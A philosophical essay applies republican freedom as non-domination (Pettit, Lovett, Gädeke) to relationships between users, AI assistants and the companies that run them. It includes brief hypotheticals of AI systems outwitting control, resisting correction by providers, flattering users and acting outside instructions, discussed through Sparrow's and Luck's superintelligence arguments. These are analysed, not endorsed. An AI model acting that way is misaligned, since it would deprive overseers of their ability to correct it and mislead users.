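# Republican non-domination as a standard for relationships between users and AI assistants

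## What republican freedom requires

Republicanism, in political philosophy, is a tradition of thinking about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to any modern party of the same name. Republicans hold that a person is free when no one has uncontrolled power to interfere in their important choices. On this view, someone subject to such a power is dominated, and therefore unfree, even if nobody ever uses it. The ideal is usually called freedom as non-domination. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit led its modern revival, and most of the argument since then has concerned citizens and states, workers and employers, or wives and husbands. Many people now use AI assistants for advice, work or companionship, and a company usually runs the assistant and can alter it. The republican ideal might explain what, if anything, is wrong with such a relationship,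 depending on how much the ideal demands.

### The kindly master

The stock example is a slave with a kindly master. The law lets the master whip the slave on a whim, but this master leaves the slave alone for years. Anyone who takes freedom to be the absence of interference, as Isaiah Berlin did, has to say that the slave is largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on this view, the slave is also freer than one with a cruel master, and that a slave becomes freer by learning to read the master's moods and stay in favor. Republicans reject both conclusions because, although these slaves may have better lives, their masters' power over them is undiminished. Frederick Douglass, a former slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

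In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) explains republican freedom by comparing a person's options to doors. Thomas Hobbes thought a choice was unfree only if something blocked the option the person preferred. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, so he required every door to be open, including those the person has no wish to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper. If someone can shut any door at will, others can walk through only with that person's permission. A slave who humours the master is in much the same position as Berlin's prisoner, because changing the master's mood, like changing one's own wants, leaves the confining power in place.

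The two ideas of freedom also differ when there is interference without domination. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Tonight she pleads and Bob refuses. Bob interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her own instructions and must answer to her for how he carries them out.

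Interference can still be harmful even without domination. In a community that regulated every detail of life by known and non-arbitrary rules, people would escape domination but have hardly any choices left. Most of us would not want to live there, which suggests that non-interference has some value of its own. Republicans have not settled how to combine that value with non-domination.

The example of the kindly master also shows how freedom differs from welfare and autonomy, about which there are competing theories. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and a kind master improves it without making the slave free. Autonomy is governing oneself by one's own values and reasons, and a slave may have firm values and clear reasons while still living at the master's mercy.

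### Pettit's definition

Most later writers start from a definition of domination that Pettit published in 1997. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, divides it into three parts. One party must be able to interfere with another, must be able to do so "on an arbitrary basis", and must have this power over at least some choices that are open to the weaker party.

The capacity to interfere has to be more or less ready for use, so a villain who left the gun at home is only a potential dominator. The holder also has to know about the capacity. Someone who walks through a park unaware of the gun in their bag dominates nobody. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) keeps this requirement, holding that a person who has the material means of interfering but is unaware of them does not have the power. The dominated person doesn't need to know about the power, so someone who finds out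 years later that somebody held it over them was unfree the whole time.

The third part is that the person must be able to make the choice if no one stops them. For someone too ill to travel, the question of whether they are free to choose where to go does not yet arise, even if others would also stop them. Republicans take such obstacles seriously, and Pettit wants the state to help remove them, but they treat them as limits on capacity rather than as domination, which requires someone who holds power over the person.

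Domination also comes in degrees. One person's power over another may be fleeting or lasting, and using it may have minor or serious consequences for the person who holds it. Gädeke excludes fleeting cases altogether. In her view, a mugger with a passing opportunity does not dominate the victim unless wider norms and practices support the mugger's power. Pettit considers this domination even without that support. Both agree that slavery and traditional marriage, where law and custom hold the power in place, involve domination.

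### Four ways to interfere

The 2026 restatement starts from a single choice among options X, Y and Z. Another agent interferes in that choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The choice is dominated if some agent has the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses a bicycle to illustrate three ways one person can affect another's options. Destroying your bicycle by running it over removes the option of riding it. Slashing the tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding it after a repair. If you are credulous and easily cowed, telling you that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option.

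Replacing an option can hinder a person's choice even when the new option is better. A penalty replaces option X with what Pettit calls X-minus, which is a different option as long as the person cares about the penalty. A reward the person can refuse leaves X available and adds X-plus. If the person cannot refuse it, the reward replaces X and counts as a hindrance, however welcome it is.

Misrepresenting an option leaves the option itself available, and some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, hold that only prevention takes away freedom. Pettit's answer is mostly an appeal to intuition: inducing someone to misunderstand their options surely reduces their freedom in choosing, and a theory that left this out would make freedom a less demanding and less important ideal. That is a little thin, but the doorkeeper example supplies a better reason. The doorkeeper is objectionable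 because someone else's will ends up controlling what you do. A person who can make you believe that a door is locked has the same control over whether you use it as a person who can lock it, and may well find that control easier to exercise, since you will not try the handle. It would therefore be odd to object to locking the door because it gives someone control over you, but not to lying about whether it is locked.

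Pettit counts both deception and the manipulation of how someone perceives or understands an option as interference. But in his account an agent must interfere knowingly, so an honest mistake about train times is not interference, even though it may harm you as much as a lie.

### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

The hardest word to interpret in the 1997 definition is "arbitrary". It is closer to "discretionary" than to "random", since a slave who can predict the master perfectly is still a slave. But republicans don't count all discretionary power as arbitrary. Congress gives the Federal Reserve discretion over monetary policy, and they would not say this makes Americans unfree so long as the Fed answers to a shared understanding of its goals and the means it may use. Nor does "arbitrary" mean "unjust", though critics took it that way, and some of Pettit's early phrasing about power that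 fails to track people's interests encouraged that reading. If it did, nobody could say who was free without first settling what justice requires, and the theory of freedom would expand into a theory of everything good.

Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference, though the two phrases are easily confused. The first is a power that nothing checks, and whether a power is unchecked is a descriptive question. The second sounds like a power to treat people badly. His later books mostly replace "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a clearer word for the same thing.

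Republican freedom requires an external check on the power one person holds over another. A master's promise to be gentle is not enough, and neither is a gentle character, because the master still has the power to interfere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit accepts an internal restraint only if it actually disables the person, as a deep-seated neurosis would. Republicans prefer the protection of law, which Pettit compares to antibodies that make a person immune just by being in the blood, whether or not the person knows they are there. Several critics object that a power nobody is likely to use takes away little or no freedom.

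### Dominated choices and dominated people

If domination is just the unchecked power to interfere with someone's choices, almost everyone is dominated by somebody. For example, nothing stops a stranger from taking the last seat in a café just before you reach it. A theory that put this in the same category as slavery would be hard to take seriously.

Pettit distinguishes a dominated choice from a dominated person. Domination of a choice may always be somewhat bad, but it becomes clearly objectionable when the choice is among what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society. His examples include managing your own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house and entering contracts. The 2024 chapter adds freedom of thought and the freedom to change jobs.

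The basic liberties have to be choices that everyone can exercise at once, so taking whatever you like cannot be one of them. They should also keep their appeal when many people exercise them. This rules out speaking to an assembled audience whenever you please, because nobody would enjoy it if everyone did it. Only the most general liberties need to be listed, because they cover the specific ones. If you are free to communicate what you think, you are free to convey particular messages, within the limits that other people's liberties set.

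The list can change with technology, which leaves limited room for AI assistants. Using a particular app looks like one of the narrower choices. The case for republican concern would be stronger if it rested on something more general that people now do with an assistant's help, such as forming opinions or managing their affairs.

Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel, so a timid person whom the law protects well passes and a defiant slave who fears nobody fails. The protection need not be absolute. It can leave trivial penalties alone, and the prospect of being shunned is sometimes enough to restrain the powerful.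 People also do not need equal wealth, so someone who travels by private plane and someone who travels by bus may both be free by this test.

Pettit's eyeball test is rough. He says that local standards decide what counts as a good reason for fear, and those standards can be poor. The test also fits companies awkwardly, since a person can't look a company in the eye. But we can still ask whether the person has good reason to act cautiously because of what the company could do to them. Pettit lists the relationship between corporations and consumers among those where domination may arise.

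### Lovett's conditions, and whether rules are enough

Frank Lovett, the other main architect of the theory, began with a more sociological account. In his 2010 work, domination required a relationship in which what one party does depends partly on what the other does. It also required an imbalance of power and an exit cost, meaning what a person loses by leaving the relationship for the best available alternative. Finally, the stronger party's power had to be arbitrary, which for Lovett meant that no effective, publicly known rules constrained it. A worker who can easily move to an equally good job depends very little on their current boss, probably too little for domination.

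These conditions may not all be separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a suggestion that having power over someone simply means controlling something they cannot get elsewhere. If so, the difficulty of leaving a relationship and the imbalance of power within it are two measures of the same thing.

By 2022 Lovett no longer thought domination required an imbalance of power. He changed his mind because of an argument by Andreas Schmidt about two perfectly matched gunslingers in a lawless place. Each could kill the other by drawing first, so if domination is exposure to somebody's uncontrolled power, each dominates the other. Lovett also came to speak of the ability to frustrate a person's choices, and to allow that any sort of public constraint on that ability might help reduce domination.

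Lovett and Pettit disagree about what it takes to control a power. In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett departs from the main conception of arbitrariness, holding that rules are enough if they are effective, known to everyone concerned, and still hold when circumstances change. Pettit requires that the people subject to the power share in controlling it.

Lovett's test case is a society in which one group exercises unrestrained power over the others. The weaker groups cannot challenge this, so they ask only that the privileges of the powerful be written down and that independent judges enforce them to the letter. The powerful agree, since the rules favour them anyway. Lovett thinks this reduces domination. People now know where they stand, and no single member of the ruling group can invent new abuses on a whim. But in 2010 he also said that Jim Crow or apartheid might have stopped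 being domination if officials had followed explicit rules strictly enough, though he thought they would still have been oppressive in some other sense.

That is hard to accept. Pettit's 2026 paper, which discusses the state and does not address Lovett's case, shows what is missing. The rule of law can stop a government from singling out individuals, because it requires like cases to be treated alike, but the government can still choose whichever uniform laws it pleases. To curb that power, people need some say in who governs and some way to contest what those in power do, in court, in the media or on the street.

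Pettit's view has its own weakness, since hardly any individual citizen meaningfully controls a modern state. He can say that each should have an equal share in controlling it, but then his definition seems to rely on a notion of fairness, which it was supposed to avoid. He falls back on what he calls the tough-luck test. Someone who loses out, say because a prison is being built near their home, should have good reason to think that this was bad luck under a system they share in running, and that no hostile will was needed to produce it.

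Pettit wants the rule of law too, so the two agree that enforced public rules reduce domination. They disagree about whether such rules could ever be enough. Pettit seems to be right that they could not, because when one side can write and change the rules alone, the other side still depends indirectly on its will.

### One employer, from start to finish

Pettit gives the example of an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. Suppose the worker is a warehouse clerk and an election is coming.

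The clerk has three options and is able to take any of them: speak for the government, speak against it, or keep quiet. Firing the clerk for speaking against the government would interfere by replacing that option with "speak against the government and lose your job". The employer knows that the law allows this, and no court or union stands in the way, so the employer has an uncontrolled power to interfere. The employer is easygoing and lets everybody say what they like, and when the clerk gives a fiery speech in the canteen, nothing happens. On the republican view, the clerk still spoke with the employer's permission, so the choice was dominated. Because speaking your mind is a basic liberty, the clerk is dominated as a person too, and fails the eyeball test for as long as there is good reason to check the employer's expression before speaking.

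If the employer could only move the clerk to a worse parking space, the penalty would probably be too trivial to matter. If another warehouse across the road were hiring at the same wage, there would be little or no domination on Lovett's early account, because the clerk could leave so easily. Pettit could reach much the same conclusion by saying that being fired had become a small penalty.

Now suppose the company adopts a written rule that anyone who criticises the government will be dismissed, and an independent arbitrator applies it to the letter. The company cannot waive the rule or change it on a whim, so the clerk knows that criticising the government will lead to dismissal. By Lovett's early standard, the company's power is no longer arbitrary, although the clerk is less able to speak than before. By Pettit's standard, it is still arbitrary, because the clerk had no say in making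 the rule and cannot contest it. A law against political dismissals would satisfy both standards if the clerk could invoke it before a tribunal and had a say, as a voter, in making it.

### What an assistant is made of

An assistant is a conversational or agentic AI system that a person uses for advice, work or companionship. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and can change or withdraw it. An assistant has several parts, and different people can change different parts, although the user sees a single thing.

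The model is the trained program that produces the replies. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers fixed by training, and the provider can retrain it or replace it with another. Ordinary users cannot alter it, though some products let them choose from a menu of models. If the developer has released the numbers for download, however, anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it can keep the same version for as long as they like or retrain it themselves.

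Along with the user's words, the model receives text instructions from the provider that set its role, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. A business that builds its own product on the model usually adds instructions too. Users often cannot read any of these instructions. Many products let users write standing preferences, but the provider's instructions generally override them if the two conflict.

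Users tend to have the most say over memory, the notes that the system stores from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. They can often read these notes, delete them or switch the feature off, but the provider decides what the memory can hold and how the system uses it. The provider also designs the interface, which is the app or website, including its buttons, notifications and default settings. Users can adjust only what the settings page allows.

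A change to any of these parts can affect what a person can choose or what they believe about their choices. If a provider withdraws a model that someone relies on throughout their working day, that appears to remove an option. Moving the model to a more expensive subscription replaces one. If the provider adds a hidden instruction to disparage a rival's product, the user gets a misrepresented option in what reads like friendly advice. The model produces the words in that last case, but someone at the company wrote the instruction, and Pettit's definition requires an agent who knows about the power and can use it at will.

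## Whether the company or the assistant holds the power

Someone wrote that hidden instruction, so it is easy to identify who held the power. This is harder when an assistant slants its advice in a way that nobody at the company intended or noticed. A company that wants to correct the slant may also fear losing customers to a rival. The power over the user might then lie with the company, the assistant, or no one in particular.

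### Why a dominator has to be an agent

Pettit and Lovett both hold that only an agent can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a complaint about domination is always a complaint against other people, so bad weather that keeps you at home for a week dominates you only in a metaphorical sense. A storm has no will, so nobody has to keep its favor the way a slave has to keep the favor of even a kindly master, on whose will the slave depends.

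Pettit sets a low bar for agency, counting any system that can reliably bring about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of those circumstances. Lovett requires more, namely a general ability to act intentionally on beliefs and desires. Groups can qualify as well as individuals. Pettit's example is a local council that looks at dangers on the roads, in the schools or on the beach and decides what to do about each. The lifesavers it hires are a simpler group agent, with a ready plan for each of a few emergencies. The council would dominate people if it could discriminate at will against the residents of one part of town, and the lifesavers would if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim.

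Once we accept that groups can dominate, it is hard to limit what counts as domination. Keith Dowding pointed out that some set of other people could always stop you from doing what you want if they joined forces. If that is domination, no one ever escapes it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argued that this problem makes republican freedom contradictory, because citizens need enough power to resist their government, but a people with that much power could also dominate any one of its members.

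Pettit's answer relies on his further condition that dominators must know of their power. Hostile racists in a café dominate someone who walks in, as a group, if each of them knows that the others would back him up in telling that person to get out. Students in an ordinary lecture room could also chase the professor off campus if they all charged at once, but no student has any reason to expect the rest to join in. Pettit thinks the students could become a group with power over the professor but are not one already. Niko Kolodny, a critic of republicanism, objects that people will probably discover such powers sooner or later. Pettit agrees, but says this only makes domination likely in the future.

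The knowledge condition has some odd results. Suppose a provider could use its records to work out which users are lonely enough to pay more, but nobody at the company has thought of this. Then an analyst does, and tells the management. On Pettit's view, many people have just become less free, although the product has not changed. But it would be stranger to say that the company could already exploit their loneliness at will when no one there knew that it could. A company that carefully avoids finding out is a harder case, since it seems to know enough about its power to avoid learning more.

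### The provider

A provider easily passes the test of agency. Its managers assess the market and the product, make plans and direct other people to carry them out, much as the council does. It also knows about most of its power over users, because it routinely retrains models, rewrites instructions, changes prices and closes accounts.

A provider may be able to dominate its users even though it has never heard of most of them. Gädeke reports that, on Pettit's account, a gunman does not dominate a visitor at the far end of the park whom he has not yet seen. But a council can dominate the residents of a district without knowing their names, as long as it knows that they are there and that it can treat them worse than others. A provider knows that much about its users, and it can usually single out an account when it wants to.

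Knowledge inside a company is also uneven. An engineer may notice that an update has made the assistant flatter people, while the managers who could reverse the update do not know. The company arguably does not know about the flattery until someone who can act on its behalf learns of it. But it does know that it can make the assistant more or less flattering. Pettit's condition concerns knowledge of the power, which a company can have while unaware of many of the power's effects.

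This distinction helps in judging an argument by Jonne Maas, a philosopher of technology, that the developers of AI systems dominate the people subject to those systems. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) discusses health care, finance, the courts and public administration, which people depend on to exercise their basic liberties. Someone who does not get the treatment they need, for example, may be too ill to look for work. AI systems increasingly shape decisions in these fields, so their developers and the organisations that deploy them gain power over those liberties. If the people affected cannot control that power, they are dominated.

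Maas argues that we often cannot hold such systems to account, because even experts may be unable to say how a system got from its input to its output. Even a good explanation would not be enough. A dictator might explain exactly when, how and why he was going to interfere with his subjects, and they would be no better able to stop him.

Maas (2025) gives a longer version in *Freedom in the Digital Age*. It emphasises that people can leave a social media site but can hardly opt out of hospitals and benefit offices. It also widens interference to include withholding the means to a goal when one could have supplied them, as when a system refuses somebody a benefit. Pettit's list does not include this. He could still count refusing people a benefit they are entitled to, since that removes an option they had, but he would probably not count every refusal.

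Several of Maas's examples involve bias. One system consistently underestimated how much health care Black patients needed, and facial recognition at the US border failed to recognise Black asylum seekers, who then could not file their claims. These harms are serious, but if the developers did not know what their systems were doing, they were not interfering in Pettit's sense, any more than someone who gives the wrong train time by honest mistake. The developers did know that they could decide how the system would score people, and that the patients and asylum seekers had no say in it. The case for domination is stronger if it rests on that power, with the biased results as a warning of what may happen when nobody outside can check it.

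The argument needs some adjustment to apply to assistants. Patients do not choose the hospital's software, whereas most people who use an assistant chose it themselves and may be able to leave. On the other hand, a doctor can overrule a hospital's system on a patient's behalf, and an assistant's user usually has no one in that role.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already dominate people, both individually and as political communities. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring opens a private browser window so that ring advertisements won't follow him across his devices and perhaps spoil the surprise. No one has interfered with him, but Hamilton thinks he resembles a slave who flatters the master to avoid punishment. Other examples are weightier. In research that Facebook helped to carry out, people who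 saw more positive or more negative posts began to share more of the same emotion. Elon Musk complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some posts on X before an important election there, and the Turkish public had no way to hold him to account.

Hamilton accepts that recent research has calmed some fears about social media, but holds that the companies' power makes people unfree whether or not anyone uses it. Hamilton argues that deleting an account does not solve the problem, because avoiding Google's data collection would mean almost giving up the internet, and people who leave a platform still live under politicians whom its other users helped to elect.

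Nearly all of this evidence comes from advertising and social media, so it may not apply to assistants. In the one case involving ChatGPT, Victor Miller used it to build a chatbot that would stand for mayor, and OpenAI cut off his access. This is a good example of a provider withdrawing a service at will, though Miller was not a typical user.

The engagement ring is a weaker example than Hamilton suggests. The stakes are low, as the paper acknowledges, and nobody at the advertising company knows or cares about the proposal. Taking precautions against a process that no one is directing at you is more like carrying an umbrella than flattering a master. The company's decision to track shoppers across devices is a better target for criticism. The Facebook research is closer to what republicans have in mind, because researchers deliberately changed what users saw to find out how they would react.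 A provider could presumably vary an assistant's tone for the same purpose.

### A friendly master

Hamilton often writes as if the algorithms themselves had the power to interfere at will. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms cannot dominate anybody because they have no wills or intentions. They say being governed by algorithms might even leave people freer than being governed by officials with moods and prejudices. But they add that an algorithm must not simply pass on the will of its creators. If a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions.

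An assistant may now pass the test of agency. If you ask one to book a trip and the direct flight is full, it can book a connection instead. In doing so it pursues a goal while keeping track of changing circumstances, which is about all that Pettit's definition requires. Lovett's definition also requires beliefs and desires, and people disagree about whether an assistant has any. It is also debatable whether an assistant meets the knowledge condition. One with access to your email can tell you that it can delete your messages, and can consider this when deciding what to do. That may not amount to awareness, but it at least allows the assistant to use the power.

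In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) asks what would follow if a machine were far more intelligent than any human. Many people who fear such a superintelligence hope to make it friendly, so that it would keep caring about human interests. Sparrow disagrees with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that we would be lucky if the machines kept us as pets.

His argument starts from Pettit's 1997 definition of domination. A superintelligence could interfere in our choices without having to take account of our interests because, according to the people who worry about it, it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. Making it friendly would change its aims but leave it just as able to interfere. Even a friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate us, since we would be like the pets of a kind owner, free only for as long as it allowed.

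Sparrow compares a friendly machine that would interfere only for our own good to a benevolent dictator, and argues that we would be free under such a power only if we could resist it. He sees some merit in the suggestion that the machine would ask us what we wanted and then carry it out, as an executive carries out the decisions of a legislature. But republicans require more of a government than listening. Citizens must also be able to stop it if its reasons do not convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

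The hardest case is a machine built so that it could never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican ideas to their limits. He distinguishes a machine that never will want to harm us from one that is incapable of wanting to. The first could still harm us if it wanted to, so we depend on its wishes, however steady they are. The second would leave us free, but Sparrow doubts that we could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If we did, we might lock in a mistaken idea of our interests. He also wonders whether something incapable of certain desires would be a genuine agent.

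The first part of this reply fits Pettit's demand that an internal restraint actually disable the person. The doubt about agency helps Sparrow less, because if the machine is not an agent, then by republican standards it cannot dominate anyone, and we should worry about whoever fixed its desires.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies by replacing the machine in the argument with God. Following the philosopher Richard Swinburne, Luck supposes that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. God would interfere only for good reasons, and might even consult us first, but we could not overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck also uses the comparison with God to answer the doubt about agency. A perfectly good God cannot want anything immoral, and you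 probably cannot want to torture a child for fun, but we do not usually conclude that either God or you lack agency.

Luck is writing for people who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, rather than for those content to hope there is none. He suggests that they give up the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which technology has made humanity decadent and fearful, and we decide to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten our luxuries. We succeed if our superintelligence can never act against our interests. Luck thinks it would plainly be better if it could, because it would then stop us. He compares this with parents, who arguably should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of intimacy and care. He thinks we should want as much freedom as we can have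 while leaving a good overseer able to step in when that is right, but he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be such an overseer.

Luck's reply leaves most of Sparrow's argument intact, since it accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and disputes only how bad that would be. The story about the aliens is also weaker than it looks. Destroying other civilisations could never be a basic liberty, because it is incompatible with everyone else's liberties, so a republican can want something that would prevent it. Republicans object to a power that could just as easily prevent anything else we did, with nobody able to check its reasons. Parents are a better example, but Luck himself says that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not.

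### What carries over to present assistants

Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that no one can control, but providers can retrain, restrict or withdraw current assistants. Although an agent that acts outside its instructions may do real damage before anybody notices, the provider can normally still shut it down. The provider therefore has the kind of final check that Sparrow looks for, whereas a user can stop using the assistant but cannot correct it.

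An assistant could dominate someone even though it has a provider above it. Pettit's lifesavers work for the council, but they would still dominate the swimmers if they could turn people away at will. An assistant that managed somebody's money and messages with no one checking its work might be in a similar position. For now, though, an assistant's dispositions come largely from training and instructions that the provider chose and can revise, so the user depends far more on the provider's will than on any will the assistant may have.

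If you download a model, the company that trained it no longer has any say over your copy, so any remaining domination would have to come from the model. But you can switch it off or delete it whenever you like, so it would be odd to say that it dominates you, even though it may still mislead you and you have good reason to be careful with it.

Sparrow's point about friendliness does carry over, with the provider in the role of the kind owner. An assistant may be honest and helpful, and the people who run it may mean well, but they can still change it at any time without asking its users. Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook this sort of power partly because the organisations that fund them already have so much of it over their own customers. If assistants became able to resist correction by their providers, his original argument would apply to them directly.

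### Domination without a dominator

Some republicans think it is a mistake to look for a dominator at all. Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, argues that institutions dominate people. On this view, the institution of slavery dominates the slave, and labour law dominates the worker. The usual republican view, which Hasan calls dyadic because it involves two parties, is that laws and customs help one agent dominate another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hasan objects that this makes a slaveholder essentially the same as a bandit with a gun, since both have uncontrolled power over someone and differ only in how they got it.

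Gädeke takes a middle position. She agrees that one person can dominate another, but only with the help of "peripheral agents", who sustain the relevant norms without having power over the victim themselves. She also thinks that people can suffer "systemic domination" without a particular dominator. Her example is a woman in a sexist society who avoids relationships with men, works at a helpdesk for women and lives in a female community. No man is in a position to interfere with her, but advertisements, films and remarks in the street still define her sexuality for her, and she has no standing to challenge them. Pettit would say she is at risk of domination, while Gädeke says she is already dominated.

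Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, points out that some of Kolodny's objections to republicanism lose their force against Gädeke's account, including the charge that it treats mere possibilities as domination. Gädeke identifies domination by norms that actually subordinate some people, so a gang that merely might form does not count.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives warehouse work as a possible case of domination without a dominating agent. In some warehouses, software assigns work and cuts the hours of people who fall behind, or dismisses them, using efficiency standards it generates itself. The workers usually cannot contest its decisions. But there may still be a dominating agent, because somebody at the company chose to let the software make these decisions and could take that power back.

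A better case comes from the labour republicans, who criticised industrial capitalism. A worker without land or tools may have no boss now, but will have to find one to earn a living. A translator who cannot compete without an assistant is in a similar position. If several providers offer much the same service, none of them has much power over the translator, who can easily switch. But they all reserve the right to change their product whenever they like, and the translator has to accept those terms from one of them.

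Providers may also be under pressure from the market. On William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, markets dominate producers by forcing them to make whatever is most profitable or go out of business. A provider might want its assistant to flatter people less but decide against it because it would lose too many customers.

Maas also gives a structural explanation, though it differs from Gädeke's. Maas argues that AI doesn't dominate only groups that society already marginalises, since systems such as ChatGPT have also disrupted education and writing for people who are otherwise well placed. Maas traces the problem to an economic order that leaves companies largely free to release new technology before the public has any control over it. This stretches Gädeke's idea, because the norms in her examples mark one group as inferior, while the users of AI assistants include the rich and powerful.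 But Gädeke also says that language does not dominate us, even though its rules constrain everyone, because every speaker helps shape them. Users have much less say in how an assistant behaves.

Most republicans would reply that agents dominate by means of structures. Weak laws and market pressure help explain why a provider has uncontrolled power, but the provider is still the one that can change the model tonight. This reply seems right when someone depends on a particular provider. It is less satisfying in the case of the translator, who could leave any one company and be no better off. Pettit would presumably call the translator's situation a mere risk of domination, but that makes it sound like something that has not happened yet.

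### Whom the user can complain to

If the provider holds the power, users have a complaint against it however well it has treated them. It cannot resolve the complaint with a promise, or with a concession it remains free to withdraw. So users also have a complaint against the state, for letting a company hold such power unchecked. Pettit says that a complaint may properly be directed at a bystander that can put things right, and that it need not imply blame.

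A complaint against the assistant would achieve little. It may apologise, perhaps sincerely, but it has no authority over the terms on which the company offers it. Sparrow addresses his objection to humans, who can still decide whether to build a superintelligence.

Structural domination spreads responsibility more widely. *Who Should Fight Domination?* assigns political responsibility, as distinct from moral responsibility for how each person acts, to everyone whose position helps keep the structure going, including the people it dominates. It assigns a more limited duty to bystanders. The translator would then share some of the political responsibility, because each translator who adopts an assistant makes it harder for the next one to refuse. The translator could at least join others in demanding better terms, which no single customer is likely to get, though it may seem unfair to give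 this responsibility to someone who had so little choice.

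## How far unused power reduces freedom

A user's complaint against a provider that has never done harm depends on the claim that unused power reduces freedom. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, long-standing critics of republicanism, reject that claim. They accept that a slave with a kindly master may be very unfree, but they attribute this to what the master is likely to do.

### The probability objection

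Carter and Kramer think that only prevention takes away freedom, so they measure your freedom by the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents you from making (Garnett 2022, *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*). The philosopher Moen points out that, on this view, a person who merely has the power to stop you does not make you unfree.

Defenders of the view also count the combinations of things a person can do, so the master reduces the slave's freedom more than it first seems. A robber who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep the money or stay alive, but not both. In the same way, the more likely a master is to punish insolence, the less likely it is that a slave can both answer back and escape a whipping. On this view, power reduces freedom by making interference more probable, so it reduces freedom very little when interference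 is very improbable. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer accordingly concede that whether the slave suffers interference is a matter of likelihood and contingent fact. Pettit denies that this can explain why the slave is unfree. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) says that the dispute is about the meaning of freedom, and that the merits of republican policies are a separate matter.

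Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, offer equally good assistants. Each year, each has a 1% chance of making a change that seriously harms a particular user, such as withdrawing the assistant they use. Alder can do this whenever it likes, and the risk is low only because it is happy with things as they are. Birch has to give six months' notice, and its users can appeal to an independent panel that it cannot overrule or abolish. The panel allows a harmful change only for a good reason, such as a serious security flaw, and one comes up in about one year in a hundred.

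If the risk in each year is independent of the others, the chance of ten years without a harmful change is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, with either company. Carter and Pettit could agree on that figure, and also that the change would be a loss and that making it less likely would be good. They disagree about how free the users were if the ten years pass without a harmful change. On Carter's view, Alder's users were as free as Birch's, because they ran the same risk of the same loss. On Pettit's view, Alder's users were less free, because only they needed their company's permission to keep their assistant.

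The disagreement is sharper if good reasons come up more often and Birch's yearly risk is 3%. Its users then have only a 74% chance of ten undisturbed years. Carter should say that Alder's users are freer, whereas a republican should say that Birch's are. Many sensible people would still choose Alder. Pettit can allow for this, because in his 2026 paper he separates worry about a possible harm, which should be proportional to its probability, from the objection to being under someone's power, which holds however unlikely that person is to use it. Alder's users have less reason than Birch's to worry about losing the assistant, but more reason to object to the terms on which they keep it.

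A republican might add that Alder's good record is fragile. If a new owner raised the yearly risk to 20%, the chance of ten undisturbed years would fall to about 11%, while Birch's panel would still block changes made without a good reason. But Carter would seem right to reply that the 1% should already include the chance of a takeover, in which case the republican is counting the same danger twice.

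In practice, nobody would know that Alder's risk was 1%. Ten years without an incident would be weak evidence, since a company with a 1% yearly risk would go that long without one about 90% of the time, and a company with a 5% risk about 60% of the time. Birch's users can read the panel's rules, while Alder's have to guess at the company's intentions. So even someone who cares only about probability has some reason to prefer a company that others can check, though this does not settle what freedom is.

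### Winning the company's favour

Pettit's main reply is that the probability view would let people free themselves by flattery. If an Alder user praises the company in public and it becomes less likely to withdraw the assistant as a result, the view implies that the user has become freer. Pettit finds this as absurd as the idea that prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison.

The critics can again answer by looking at combinations of actions. A user who has to flatter Alder may be able to keep the assistant, and may be able to say what they think of the company, but cannot count on doing both. Flattery makes their access more secure but leaves them less able to speak candidly, so they may be no freer overall. This is a good answer because it explains what is degrading about flattery without mentioning unused power.

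Suppose Alder's founder happens to like one user and would put up with any amount of criticism from them. No combination of options is then at risk, so the critics have to say that this user is as free as if the founder had no power over them. Pettit has to say that the founder's affection makes no difference to the user's freedom. Both claims are hard to believe. There seems to be nothing the user cannot do, but their only claim to the assistant is that the founder is fond of them.

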